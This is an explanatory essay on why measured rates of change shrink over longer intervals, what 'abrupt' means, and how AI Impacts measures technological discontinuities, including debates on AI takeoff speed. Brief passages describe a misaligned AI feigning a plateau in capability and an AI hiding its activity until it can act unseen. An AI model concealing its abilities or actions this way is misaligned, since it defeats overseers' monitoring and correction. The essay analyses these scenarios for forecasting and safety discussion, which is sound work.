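An error in measuring the level has a similar effect. If an estimate of output at the end of a period is 10% too high, the total log change is too large by ln 1.1, or about 9.5 percentage points, however long the period was. This adds almost 10 points to the annual growth rate measured over one year, about 0.1 points over a century and about 0.01 points over a millennium. If the estimates at both ends have independent errors of this size, the typical error in the one-year rate is about 13 points.

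O’Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, write the same point as an equation:

measured rate = (true change)/t + (error at the end − error at the start)/t

Errors in measuring two animals do not depend on how many years separate them. The last term is therefore inversely proportional to t, so it has a slope of −1 and is largest over the shortest intervals. Even the large errors in ancient population figures add only a small error to a rate measured over a thousand years, although the true rate may be just as small.

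### How uneven records create apparent acceleration

The intervals between data points usually get shorter towards the present, as they do in Roodman's series of world output. If rates measured over shorter intervals are also higher, a process that never sped up can look as if it did.

Suppose a quantity follows a random walk with yearly shocks of 3% and no trend. A historian measures how much it changed over the latest year, the decade before that, the century before that and the millennium before that, ignoring whether it rose or fell. The typical rates are 3%, 0.95%, 0.3% and 0.09% a year. These rates rise more than thirtyfold towards the present when plotted by date.

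If changes do not accumulate at all, the calculated rate rises even more steeply toward the present. Suppose every interval is half as long as the time from its start to the present. Dividing a constant change by the length of each interval then gives a rate inversely proportional to age, a hyperbola that approaches infinity at the present. Korotayev's curve for milestones in the history of life has the same mathematical form.

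Perreault found evidence of this problem in archaeology. He compiled 573 rates of change in the dimensions of artefacts, including the thickness of pots, the length of projectile points and the diameter of clay pipe stems. The rates were lower when measured over longer intervals, with a slope of −0.6. Because older finds tend to be further apart in time, he concluded that this effect explains at least part of the apparent acceleration of technology towards the present.

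Rate–interval scaling does not account for all historical acceleration. Perreault's rates ignore the direction of change, while estimates of economic growth usually include it. Broadberry's averages for the eighteenth and twentieth centuries cover equal lengths of time, so scaling cannot explain why British growth per head rises from 0.3% to 1.5% a year between them.

### Why evolutionary rates depend on the interval

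Biologists agree that short intervals give higher rates, but they disagree about why. One possible explanation is that evolution has been speeding up, but Harmon and colleagues reject it because rates calculated entirely from fossils, including those from short intervals in the distant past, show the same pattern. They warn that the pattern can lead researchers to "confuse the young with the fast", for example when comparing a recently formed group of species with an ancient one.

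The remaining explanations fall into two groups, estimation error and wrong models. Estimation error includes biased samples as well as faulty measurements. In 1984, for example, Gould argued that paleontologists tend to assign two fossils to the same lineage only if they look fairly similar. This leaves some of the largest long-term changes out of the data and makes estimated long-term rates too low.

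A model can also wrongly assume steady change when change comes in bursts. Some short intervals will then fall inside a burst and give very high rates. Limits on body form have a similar effect over long intervals, as Gingerich argued. Short-lived changes may also matter, because small populations often develop new traits and then die out or merge back into the rest of the species. A study over a few generations includes these changes, but most of them have disappeared after a million years.

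De Lisle and Svensson think that biologists have read too much into the pattern. They reanalysed six datasets and found a negative slope of rate on time in every one. Adding 1 to each slope gives the slope of change on time:

| Data | Slope of rate on time | Slope of change on time |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrate body size | −1.02 | −0.02 |
| Sexually selected traits, over 3–26 generations | −1.31 | −0.31 |
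| Diversity of fossil genera | −0.24 | 0.76 |
| Species diversity in 114 groups | −0.53 | 0.47 |
| Species diversity in 434 groups | −1.04 | −0.04 |
| Change within a generation, mostly in fish | −0.83 | 0.17 |

Change clearly accumulates with time only in the fossil genera and the set of 114 groups. In the other four datasets, it accumulates weakly or not at all, given the uncertainty in the slopes. The within-generation data cover periods too short for a new generation to replace the old one, so the changes cannot be evolution, but dividing those changes by time still produces the familiar pattern of higher rates over shorter periods.

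De Lisle and Svensson also compared the strength of the pattern across the six datasets, and variation in interval length alone explained 99.5% of the differences. The slopes in the table are better evidence than this figure, which comes from only six data points and depends heavily on the body-size data because they cover such a wide range of intervals. Without those data, the figure falls to 39%. Some of the match was also guaranteed, because the variance of log time is part of the equation for the pattern being explained.

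O'Meara and Beaulieu tested the role of chance by randomly reassigning the measured changes to the time intervals and recalculating the rates. In their largest dataset, of 5,886 body-size observations, a curve fitted to the real data explained 86.9% of the variation in the real rates. Curves fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6% of that same variation on average. They conclude that time-independent errors in the data cause nearly all of the pattern.

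The shuffling shows that change has little to do with elapsed time in these data, but not that measurement error is the reason. Animals that really fluctuate around a stable body size would give almost the same result. O'Meara and Beaulieu found 653 intervals with at least two measured rates, which typically varied by 59% of their average. They acknowledge that this could reflect natural variation as well as error.

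Sheets and Mitchell (2001), in *Uncorrelated change produces the apparent dependence of evolutionary rate on interval*, had already drawn this distinction. They found no significant correlation between change and elapsed time in five of seven datasets, and called the falling rates an artifact of plotting a ratio against its own denominator. But they thought the lack of correlation most likely came from real, discontinuous evolution, in which different processes govern short-term and long-term change.

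In *Three modes of evolution?*, Hansen (2024) notes that fossil series have a slope of −1, which means that changes over a hundred years are as large as changes over a hundred thousand. Over still longer periods, the slope moves towards −1/2, as in a random walk. He argues that no simple single process easily explains this shift. He hypothesizes that evolution has three connected modes, with slopes near 0 over very short intervals, near −1 over intermediate ones and near −1/2 over the longest.

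De Lisle and Svensson fitted three straight lines to the vertebrate body-size data and found slopes of −0.72, −1.19 and −0.23, all significantly different from Hansen's values. A model with eight lines fitted much better than one with three. In the sexually selected traits, they found a slope close to −1 over just a few generations, where Hansen expects one near 0.

These results count against Hansen's exact numbers, but less strongly against his general idea. The steepest of the three body-size slopes is in the middle, as he predicts, and with more than 5,000 data points, a statistical test can reject a simple model that is still roughly right. A more serious problem is that different processes can produce the same slope. In De Lisle and Svensson's simulations, random drift produced a slope of −1/2, but natural selection towards a randomly moving ideal body size could do so too. A slope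 can therefore be used to rule out some explanations, but often not to determine which of the others is correct.

The 2026 preprint on molecular evolution provides some of the best evidence that the pattern can be real. It finds that genetic changes accumulate more slowly over longer intervals along the branches of evolutionary trees, under several statistical models. The pattern disappears in simulated data with a constant rate of genetic change, so the method alone does not create it. The preprint therefore attributes the pattern to real variation in the speed of evolution, much like the uneven arrival of sediment. Errors in the real data could still contribute if the simulations left them out.

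This is compatible with De Lisle and Svensson, whose constant-rate simulations did produce falling rates, because the two studies simulated different things. Under a constant rate, genetic substitutions keep adding up, so the slope of rate on time is 0. Body size under random drift can go up and then down again, so its slope is −1/2 even though the drift never slows. A test for a constant rate therefore has to start from how the quantity accumulates.

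The time scale over which a rate is measured also affects the dating of evolutionary events. To estimate when two lineages separated, biologists often divide the genetic difference between them by a rate of change. If they apply a slow long-term average to a short burst of evolution, the burst will seem to have lasted longer than it did. According to the preprint, this matters for estimating the age of the first animals and the timing of the Cambrian Explosion.

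### Fairer comparisons

The simplest remedy is to average recent data over intervals as long as the old ones. British income per head grew by 2.4% a year between 1995 and 2007, eight times the eighteenth-century rate of 0.3%. Adding the slow years up to 2018 lowers the recent rate to about 1.4%. The fairest comparison with the eighteenth century is the full twentieth century, when growth averaged 1.5% a year, five times the earlier rate.

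When records are too scattered for this, researchers can fit a line to each group's rates and compare the lines at the same interval. Perreault did this for animals and artefacts:

| Interval | Animals (darwins) | Artefacts (darwins) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 14,707 | 21,989 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 61 | 349 | 5.7 |

Artefacts changed faster at both intervals, so his conclusion that culture evolves faster than biology does not depend on mixing short intervals with long ones. But the size of the difference varies greatly with the interval he chooses. *Morphological Evolution Is Accelerated among Island Mammals* (2006) uses the same method to compare rates of evolution in mammals.

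Re-aggregation also loses information. If growth runs at 0.1% a year for 800 years and then at 1.5% for 200, the average for the millennium is 0.38%, which doesn't show when the change happened. Sometimes there is also too little history to re-aggregate. The first interval in Roodman's series lasts 5,000 years, so the last 10,000 years would yield only two intervals of that length.

De Lisle and Svensson recommend plotting accumulated change against time, which avoids dividing by time. If the points show no upward trend, change is not accumulating, and a rate of change per year has little meaning. For a single economy, a graph of output on a logarithmic scale serves much the same purpose. Such a plot still contains errors in the levels, but they are the same size at every interval instead of becoming very large at the shortest ones.

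O'Meara and Beaulieu tried to remove the errors statistically. They modeled the rates in each dataset as the sum of a constant, a term that changes linearly with time, and a term that falls as 1/t. They attributed the last term mainly to error. In simulations, this method was better at finding the direction of a trend than comparing the slope with −1. But when the data were very noisy, it sometimes found trends in constant rates, so they advise against drawing strong biological conclusions from small estimated trends.

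Hunt (2012), in *Measuring rates of phenotypic evolution and the inseparability of tempo and mode*, instead proposes estimating a rate as part of a stated model, and derives separate measures for steady change, random walks and long-term stability. For a random walk, the natural measure is the variance of change per unit of time, or step variance. With yearly shocks of 3 points and no trend, the typical squared change over one year is 9. Over a century, the typical change is 30 points, and its square is 900, or 9 per year. The step variance is the same over both intervals, whereas an ordinary growth rate would be ten times smaller over the century.

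Hunt's simulations show that these measures are accurate at any time resolution, but only if the chosen model is true. If a quantity grows steadily by 2 points a year, its squared change per year is 4 over one year and 400 over a century, so the step variance would wrongly make change look faster over longer intervals. In real data, all three of Hunt's measures depended somewhat on the interval. *Analyzing Disparity and Rates of Morphological Evolution with Model-Based Phylogenetic Comparative Methods* adds that estimating a variance takes more data than estimating a trend. With ten independent centuries, the typical error in the variance would be about 45%.

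Researchers should report the interval with every rate, whatever method they use. Gingerich writes it as a subscript to the unit so that readers don't mistake a rate measured over a million generations for one measured over ten. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022) calculates a rate for every pair of measurements among 233 fossil specimens. It summarizes these rates with the slope of rate against time and an estimated rate for a single generation.

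The slope is useful because it shows how much the measured rate depends on the interval. The one-generation rate needs more caution, because the pairs overlap and so are not independent evidence, and because the fossils are usually many generations apart. In Hunt's simulations, one-generation rates from Gingerich's method often reflected sampling error more than the true pace of change. Under some realistic conditions, the samples were so far apart in time that no method could recover the rate.

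## What counts as abrupt: a jump, a steep rise, or a rise too fast to respond to

Even a perfectly measured growth rate does not settle whether a change was abrupt, because people use the word in at least four ways:

- A mathematical jump: the quantity goes from one value to another without passing through the values in between.
- A rise between observations: most of the change happens between one reading and the next.
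- A discontinuity: progress goes far above what the earlier trend predicted.
- A rise too fast to respond to: the change is over before someone who needed to act could do so.

The same curve can count as abrupt under one meaning but not another. Suppose a technology index has risen 5 points a year for decades. It then gains another 100 points on top of this trend, following a logistic curve that goes from 10% to 90% of the extra gain in two years.

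| Meaning | Abrupt? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical jump | No | Even at its steepest, the index gains only 0.16 points a day |
| Rise between observations | Depends on the sampling interval | Up to 99% of the extra rise fits between readings five years apart, but under 5% between monthly readings |
| Discontinuity | Yes | The extra rise equals 20 years of progress at the old pace |
| Too fast to respond to | Depends on who has to respond | Two years is a long time for an engineer and a short time for a parliament |

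### Why data cannot prove a mathematical jump

A curve is continuous at a given moment if the change in its value can be kept below any chosen amount by taking a short enough interval around that moment. To prove a jump, an observer would have to show that the change exceeds some fixed amount in every such interval, however short. A finite record can't show this because it has a shortest interval between readings and contains no information about shorter ones. If the index stood at 20 at noon and at 120 one second later, it could have risen continuously along a very steep straight line. Even with readings every millisecond, the index could have either jumped or risen steeply between two of them.

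A finite record cannot prove that a curve is continuous, because the quantity could have jumped and returned between two readings, even if the readings are nearly equal. Some quantities jump by definition. For example, the number of AI models a company has released goes straight from four to five. We know this without a chart, because a count is always a whole number.

Intuition is an unreliable guide to mathematical continuity. The philosopher Hud Hudson argued that two continuously moving objects could coincide at every moment except the last, when they are apart. *Mathematical and Physical Continuity* (Colyvan and Easwaran, 2008) shows that the motion he describes is not mathematically continuous.

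### A step and a steep cliff

Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) argues that the difference between a jump and a steep rise matters a great deal for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Kulveit starts with two graphs of a cliff. One is the Heaviside step function, which jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point, and the other is a steep but continuous slope. They look alike at low resolution, but only the slope has intermediate states. In AI, these might be systems that can reason generally within narrow limits, or systems that try to deceive people and are bad at it.

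Researchers could learn from such intermediate systems. Many researchers fear having to align a very powerful AI correctly on the first attempt, when it is already far more capable than they are. Intermediate systems would probably give them more than one attempt. Researchers might also be able to align a system of roughly human ability and then preserve that alignment as they train its successors.

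In Kulveit's example, developers keep testing a large model during training on tasks designed to reveal deception. If the ability to deceive grows continuously, he argues, the model will not go from very bad at deception to lethal in a single training step. The developers can see its scores rising and then slow or stop the training. If the ability arrives in a true jump, they get no warning from the last test before the jump.

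Kulveit's argument requires a limit on how much the ability can change per training step, which is a stronger assumption than continuity. A continuous curve can be arbitrarily steep, so nearly all of a steep change could happen within one step, just as nearly all of a 44-year rise can happen between two readings a century apart.

One commenter asked whether a discontinuity differs in practice from an AI that improves continuously from preschooler level to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit answered that an AI that learned so fast would probably have had impressive predecessors, so the rest of the world would already look different. He also argued that developers control the training time and could stop partway if their oversight were fast enough.

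The commenter then proposed a harder case, in which someone thinks of a radically new learning algorithm tomorrow and starts training. The system reaches preschool level in the first 24 hours and superintelligence in the next 24. The commenter argued that this growth would be continuous by Kulveit's definition but bring none of the promised benefits, without claiming that the scenario was realistic. Kulveit replied that continuing past human level would still be the developer's choice. He thought the necessary oversight might already be in place if, for example, people had learned from an earlier, smaller AI disaster that the technology was dangerous.

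Kulveit is right that a developer can stretch a fast process by pausing it. If a 24-hour training run saves a copy of the model every ten minutes, it produces 144 intermediate systems. A developer who stopped to test each one for a week would spend almost three years on the run. But this depends on whether the developer wants to stop and whether the tests work. Another commenter pointed out that a misaligned AI might pretend to have stopped improving at about human level until it had become much stronger.

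Another comment proposed that a continuous change is equivalent to a discontinuous one when it "gets inside your OODA loop". According to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, the phrase comes from the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, who was using it by the mid-1970s. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* explains that the letters stand for observe, orient, decide and act. Someone whose opponent moves faster than this cycle is always reacting to a situation that has already changed. On this view, a 24-hour rise is abrupt for a government but gradual for software that checks a training run every minute.

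### How long a response takes

The EU's AI Act is an example of how long a response can take. The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021, and the law entered into force about 3.3 years later, on 1 August 2024. The full response took longer, because the Commission first had to prepare the proposal, and the law's first prohibitions did not apply until six months after it entered into force.

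Suppose a transition follows a logistic curve and someone starts to respond when it is 10% complete. If it takes T years to go from 10% to 90%, and the response takes R years, then the share complete when the response takes effect is

1/(1 + 9 × 81^(−R/T))

When R equals T, the formula gives 90%, as it should. The table applies it to the commenter's 24-hour transition and to transitions of two and thirty years. For each transition, the table compares a law that takes as long as the AI Act with two faster, hypothetical responses.

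| Time from 10% to 90% | One-hour response | One-week response | 3.3-year response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| Two years | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| Thirty years | 10% | 10% | 15% |

A two-year transition would be nearly over before the law took effect, while a company that could respond within a week would lose almost no time. Noticing the change earlier would not help legislators much. If they started when a two-year transition was 1% complete, the law would take effect when it was 93% complete. For the law to take effect at 10%, they would have to start when only about 1/12,000 of the change had happened.

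The commenter who raised the 24-hour case expected people to squander two years but thought thirty years would be "a different game". The table supports this view if the response is a law like the AI Act. The commenter's own reasons were that safety problems might be too hard to solve in a year or two and that competition might prevent a pause. Kulveit was more hopeful about the two-year case because he thought AI might become good enough at manipulating people to alarm them before it reached human level in general.

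A slow transition also does not guarantee that anyone will use the time well. Eliezer Yudkowsky uses Covid as an example in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate between two AI alignment researchers. The pandemic came in fairly predictable waves, but he complains that rich countries did not rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of their own doses. The response-time test can show that a response would come too late, but not that people will respond when they have time.

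### Curves that look smooth only afterwards

Another forum commenter doubted that continuity is a fact about the world. A computer consists of continuous quantum wavefunctions at a fine enough scale. The step from hominids with pointed sticks to superintelligence is almost instantaneous on an evolutionary timescale. If a self-improving program spends a microsecond clearing its memory, it is unclear whether AI progress stops for that microsecond.

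The reply was that "continuous" describes whether events follow existing trends, so the word is more useful for making predictions than for understanding the past. Changing the time scale changes how steep a curve looks and can make a rise fit between two observations, but it doesn't change whether a forecast was badly wrong or a response came too late.

But a trend also depends on which quantity someone measures. Yudkowsky expects that people will always be able to look back and find some continuous part of a powerful AI's history. For example, the first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. He does not think such precursors would have helped anyone foresee the effects. The Wright brothers also built prototypes before their Flyer, but these were not just versions of the Flyer that flew 80% slower.

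*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (Scott Alexander, 2022) gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely. A minor journal publishes a paper about a benchmark in the year the IQ goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate is the same in both years, but people find the right measure only later.

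If people can search through many measures after the event, finding a smooth curve is weak evidence that anyone could have seen the change coming. Kulveit adds that the same search would turn up jumps, mostly in things nobody cares about. He thinks the real disagreement is about the quantities that matter.

Paul Christiano, the other participant in the debate, says in advance which quantity should be smooth. He expects AI's usefulness to improve fairly steadily, because the people who build AI are trying to make it useful. If they can build something impressive now, they could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would already have large effects. He therefore forecast that world output will double slowly before it doubles quickly.

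Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is human evolution. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the "brain tech" of humans but far less than 10% of humans' effect on the environment. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce a large gain once those abilities started to matter. Alexander compares this to a company that makes excellent products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. Its sales jump when it creates one, but few companies that care about profit would go years without one.

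Alexander says the exchange convinced him not to put much weight on the chimpanzee analogy. Yudkowsky uses it to make the narrower point that some small design changes produce large gains in general ability, and developers could stumble on one. He also argues that the effects of AI could be abrupt even if the technology improves smoothly. An AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have good reason to wait until it could hide everything before acting. Regulation might also keep useful but imperfect AI out of the economy, so economic output could stay on trend until something happened that regulators could not stop.

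Christiano's argument is strongest for abilities that companies can already sell, because many companies will be working to improve them. It is weaker for abilities that nobody is trying to improve, or that an AI has a reason to hide. One advantage of his answer is that events could contradict it, unlike the claim that some smooth curve will exist afterwards.

The 24-hour scenario depends on a new algorithm that nobody has invested in yet. *Foom & Doom 1*, an essay that defends the possibility of a sudden takeoff, estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI alignment see large language models as being on a smooth path to superintelligence, a view it rejects. A reply to the essay argues that even a completely new kind of AI would take time to pass through the human range. According to the reply, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card,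 someone with a much larger computing cluster would train a system that could automate large parts of AI research. If so, the developers in the 24-hour scenario would start in a world where AI could already do much of their research.

### Speed and smoothness

A rise can be both smooth and fast. In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), Matthew Barnett calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as past progress would lead people to expect, without one project suddenly leaping ahead of the others. His example is generative adversarial networks, a type of AI that makes images. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were almost photorealistic. Each paper improved slightly on the one before and used more computing power.

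Barnett thinks the time between human-level AI and superintelligence matters less than whether a single project breaks the earlier trend. This makes sense if the main worry is that one project will overpower all the others. For governments, the length of the transition matters more. AI-generated faces went from crude to convincing in about four years, only slightly longer than the EU took to pass the AI Act.

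Feedback could make a smooth takeoff very fast. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a loop in which each improvement in AI makes the next one easier, and notes that this "would not strictly be a discontinuity". Alexander makes the same point in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023) with Mount Everest, whose face is continuous at every millimetre but too steep to ski down safely. Tom Davidson, named in the title, built an economic model of AI progress at Open Philanthropy. He forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100%, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. He considers this takeoff gradual, but it would be too fast for a law like the AI Act to keep up with.

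Growth can also be slow after a discontinuity. If an economy's log growth rate jumped overnight from 2% to 3% a year and stayed there, the trend would break, but output would still take 23 years to double.

People in the AI debate often call a smooth takeoff "slow" and a sudden one "fast". Raymond Arnold objects to calling it "slow" in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*. He weakly expects a smooth takeoff to take less calendar time on average, because AI would start helping with AI research earlier, whereas in a sudden takeoff it would contribute little until near the end. Arnold prefers "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", and worries that "slow" will lead policymakers to think they have more time than they do.

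For example, suppose human-level AI requires 20 units of research and human researchers complete one unit a year. If AI contributes nothing until the work is finished, the research takes 20 years. If each completed unit lets AI contribute an extra 0.1 units a year, the research takes 11 years, and the final unit takes about four months.

This comparison assumes that both paths need the same amount of research, and Yudkowsky rejects that kind of assumption. In his view, the date when superintelligence becomes reachable depends on how AI works, so we cannot change the shape of the takeoff on a graph and keep that date fixed. He would draw the slow path starting a little before the fast path peaks, then climbing gradually and reaching a high level later. Arnold's criticism of the word "slow" is still valid, because smoothness alone does not show which path finishes first.

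### Calendar time, effort and economic doublings

Changing the horizontal axis can also make a jump look smaller. Kulveit distinguishes continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning time, and mentions AlphaGo and AlphaZero, DeepMind's Go-playing programs. Yudkowsky counts AlphaGo as a break in the trend of Go-playing ability, but Kulveit says the jump is much less pronounced if the axis shows something like the effort spent on learning.

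Suppose a program gains 10 points of playing strength each time its developers multiply the training effort by ten. If the field's effort grows tenfold every five years, strength rises by 2 points a year. Then one company uses 1,000 times as much effort as anyone before it, and strength rises by 30 points at once, which would have taken 15 years at the earlier rate. Plotted against time, this is a jump, but the new program still lies on the old straight line when strength is plotted against the logarithm of effort.

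Both graphs are correct. The second shows that the relation between effort and strength has not changed, so the abrupt part was the company's decision to spend so much more. The second graph is the better one for predicting how strong a program will be at a given level of effort. Predicting when that program will arrive also requires predicting the effort, which the graph does not help with.

A graph can also make smooth growth look abrupt. A commenter on Kulveit's post imagined a graph of AI power against computing power. If an AI starts to improve itself without extra hardware, its power rises vertically on that graph, although it may rise smoothly over time.

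Alexander also tries measuring time as a share of each process's total history. He counts 500 million years of evolution since the Cambrian and starts the history of AI in 1955. The seven million years between chimpanzees and humans then correspond to about one year of AI research, which is how long AI would take to go from chimpanzee level to human level. Alexander calls the comparison "very very unlikely and forced". Nothing in biology or computer science suggests that the two histories should advance in proportion.

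A further option is to count economic doublings instead of years. World output currently doubles about every 25 years. If growth sped up, a law that took as long as the AI Act would span a much larger part of the change:

| Doubling time of world output | Doublings in 3.3 years | Growth in output while the law passes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.13 | 10% |
| 4 years | 0.8 | 77% |
| 1 year | 3.3 | Almost tenfold |

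The logarithm of output plotted against the number of times output has doubled is always a straight line, so this axis is informative only for other quantities. Counting doublings suits activities that speed up with the economy, such as research carried out by AI, while calendar time suits activities that don't, such as elections and public consultations. If legislators used AI to work faster, they would need less time than the AI Act's 3.3 years.

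## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched the history of technology for discontinuities, or sudden jumps in progress. It measured each jump by the number of years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same progress. Using years lets us compare jumps in quantities with no common unit, such as bridge length and bomb power. The group wanted a baseline for judging how likely AI is to advance in jumps.

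### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* amounts to four steps:

1. Choose a metric and collect its record values over time.
2. Work out the previous rate of progress, which is the average between the last record and some earlier one.
3. Divide the new gain by that rate to get the years of progress it represents.
4. Subtract the years that passed since the last record.

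As a formula, this is

discontinuity = (new value − last value)/previous rate − years elapsed

In the group's example, a metric stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a development takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. If the earlier trend is exponential, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values.

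AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large. "Substantial" covers both.

The size of a jump can depend on the choice of metric. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, counts as a discontinuity of 2,085 years in the speed of sending a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship (Grace 2020, a blog post by one of the project's main researchers).

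### One large jump or two moderate ones

Suppose the metric goes from 600 to 840 in five years. At the old rate of 2 units a year, that gain of 240 units would have taken 120 years, so there is a large discontinuity of 115 years. Then a historian finds a record of 720 from halfway through. Each half now has a gain of 120 units in 2.5 years, which gives a discontinuity of 57.5 years. One extra observation has turned the large discontinuity into two moderate ones. With twelve equal steps, one every five months, each step would be 9.6 years ahead of the trend and none would count as a discontinuity.

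If the previous rate stays fixed, the parts add up to 115 years no matter how many records fall in between. That total is how far the metric has moved ahead of its old trend.

AI Impacts does not keep the rate fixed, however. It reconsiders the trend at every record, so the first step usually raises the rate used to judge the second. The size of this effect depends on how long the earlier trend lasted:

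| Baseline for the second step | Units per year | Second discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate, not updated | 2 | 57.5 years |
| Average since 100 years before the first step | 3.1 | 35.9 years |
| Average since 20 years before the first step | 7.1 | 14.4 years |
| First step treated as a new trend | 48 | 0 years |

The group's rules exclude the last row. The group generally recognises a faster growth mode only at the third point, after two discontinuities in a row. A third step of the same size would then count as ordinary progress. If the rise from 600 to 840 had six equally spaced records, the group might therefore report only two discontinuities, of at most 19 years each.

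A trend break can also count as a discontinuity even if the metric never jumps. Suppose progress speeds up from 2 units a year to 42 and stays there. If the next measurement comes after one year, the metric is 20 years ahead of its old trend. If it comes after five years, the metric is 100 years ahead, enough to count as a large discontinuity.

This may help explain one of the project's findings. Grace counted 15 trends with a fairly sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. She suggests that a discontinuity may be a sign of more fast progress to come, though she calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Some of the overlap probably comes from the method.

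Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance below some temperature. The highest such temperature had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987, one year after the previous record, a new material raised it by 58 kelvin, which put the record 140 years ahead of the earlier trend. Progress then continued at about 5.7 kelvin a year. A year at that faster rate would have put the record only 13 years ahead, so the faster rate can't explain the whole jump.

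### Judgement calls that depend on time scale

The researchers also have to decide where the earlier trend begins. Suppose a metric stays at 100 from 1900 to 1967, climbs steadily to 340 by 1991 and reaches 640 in 1992. The last gain is a discontinuity of 29 years if measured against the average rate of progress since 1967, but 113 years if measured against the average rate since 1900. AI Impacts would normally use the later start here, but real series often have no such clear change in slope.

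The Eiffel Tower shows how much this choice can matter. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* gives it a discontinuity of about 10,000 years in the height of the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years in the height of the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time. Both figures measure the same 131-metre increase over the Washington Monument, which was finished five years earlier.

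The difference comes from the baseline. The all-time record barely rose between Lincoln Cathedral in 1311 and the Washington Monument in 1884, so the researchers averaged its growth from about 10,000 BCE, which gives 1.4 centimetres a year. The other series has more entries because shorter buildings took the title when old spires fell. Several new records in the 1870s and 1880s let the researchers start a new trend, and the 54-year figure matches growth of 2.2 metres a year between 1874 and 1884. The 54-year figure better suits a reader who sees the tower as part of a late nineteenth-century building boom.

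A shorter baseline can make a discontinuity larger. Land speed records have no discontinuity of more than ten years when compared with average progress across all records. When the researchers divided the series into several linear trends, they found four discontinuities of 12 to 25 years. Before the first jet-propelled car, the record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, so the next gains equaled more years of progress when measured against that short baseline.

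The size of a jump in years also depends on the shape of the earlier trend. AI Impacts treats progress as linear or exponential unless the data clearly follow something else, and leans toward exponential in ambiguous cases. Its researchers judge the fit by eye.

An advance known only to have happened between 2010 and 2015 is dated to 2015. If earlier progress was 2 units a year, a rise from 600 in 2005 to 800 represents 100 years of progress, so it is a 95-year discontinuity if dated to 2010 and a 90-year one if dated to 2015. The later date gives a more conservative estimate for this advance, but it also shortens the wait for the next record, which makes the next discontinuity five years larger.

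Step four of the method has a similar effect after a standstill. If the metric stays at 600 for a century and then reaches 800, the gain is worth 100 years of earlier progress and 100 years have passed, so the discontinuity is zero. With a reading every year, the discontinuity would be at least 99 years, because only one year separates the last reading from the jump. Counting catch-up as zero makes sense for judging whether a metric has left its long-term trend, but the change would seem abrupt to anyone who had watched the metric stand still for a century.

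### What the investigation found

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It counts both discontinuities and the events that caused them, since one event can affect several trends. For example, the first non-stop transatlantic flight caused discontinuities in the trends for passengers and for military payloads.

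| | Substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events responsible | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

A discontinuity is "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend. On average, large robust discontinuities made up only 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of the total progress in a trend. Neither of the two AI trends had a substantial discontinuity. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image-recognition contest that a program called AlexNet won in 2012. The trend before AlexNet was only two years long.

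The researchers searched for jumps, so these numbers do not measure how often technology jumps in general. They collected around ninety suggestions, partly by offering a bounty, and searched online for abrupt-looking graphs. AI Impacts therefore describes its frequencies as "a loose upper bound" for similar trends. The group probably also missed some discontinuities, because it examined certain trends over short periods and excluded points where it suspected gaps in the earlier data. Most of the discontinuities it found came after 1800, which could reflect better records as well as faster progress.

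### The early pyramids

The Pyramid of Djoser, built in Egypt around 2650 BCE, has one of the largest discontinuities in the collection. The baseline comes from only three earlier structures, with heights increasing from 5 metres around 10,000 BCE to 13 metres around 4000 BCE, a log growth rate of 0.016% a year. At that rate, growing from 13 metres to Djoser's 62.5 metres would have taken 9,860 years. It took 1,350, so the discontinuity is about 8,500 years, which AI Impacts rounds to 9,000.

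A missing record would not remove the discontinuity. If archaeologists found a 30-metre temple from 3300 BCE, the old rate would still give two discontinuities of about 4,000 years or more. An error in the last height before Djoser's pyramid would matter more. The 13-metre structure is a ziggurat, and Grace notes that it seems to have supported a temple of about the same height. Raising the figure to 26 metres cuts Djoser's discontinuity by nearly four-fifths, to about 1,800 years, which is still large.

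The Meidum Pyramid followed about 40 years later and reached 92 metres. Because the Pyramid of Djoser had already more than doubled the average growth rate, Meidum counts as a discontinuity of 1,074 years, compared with about 2,400 at the old rate. Grace does not consider this discontinuity robust, because the trend was unclear after one such leap.

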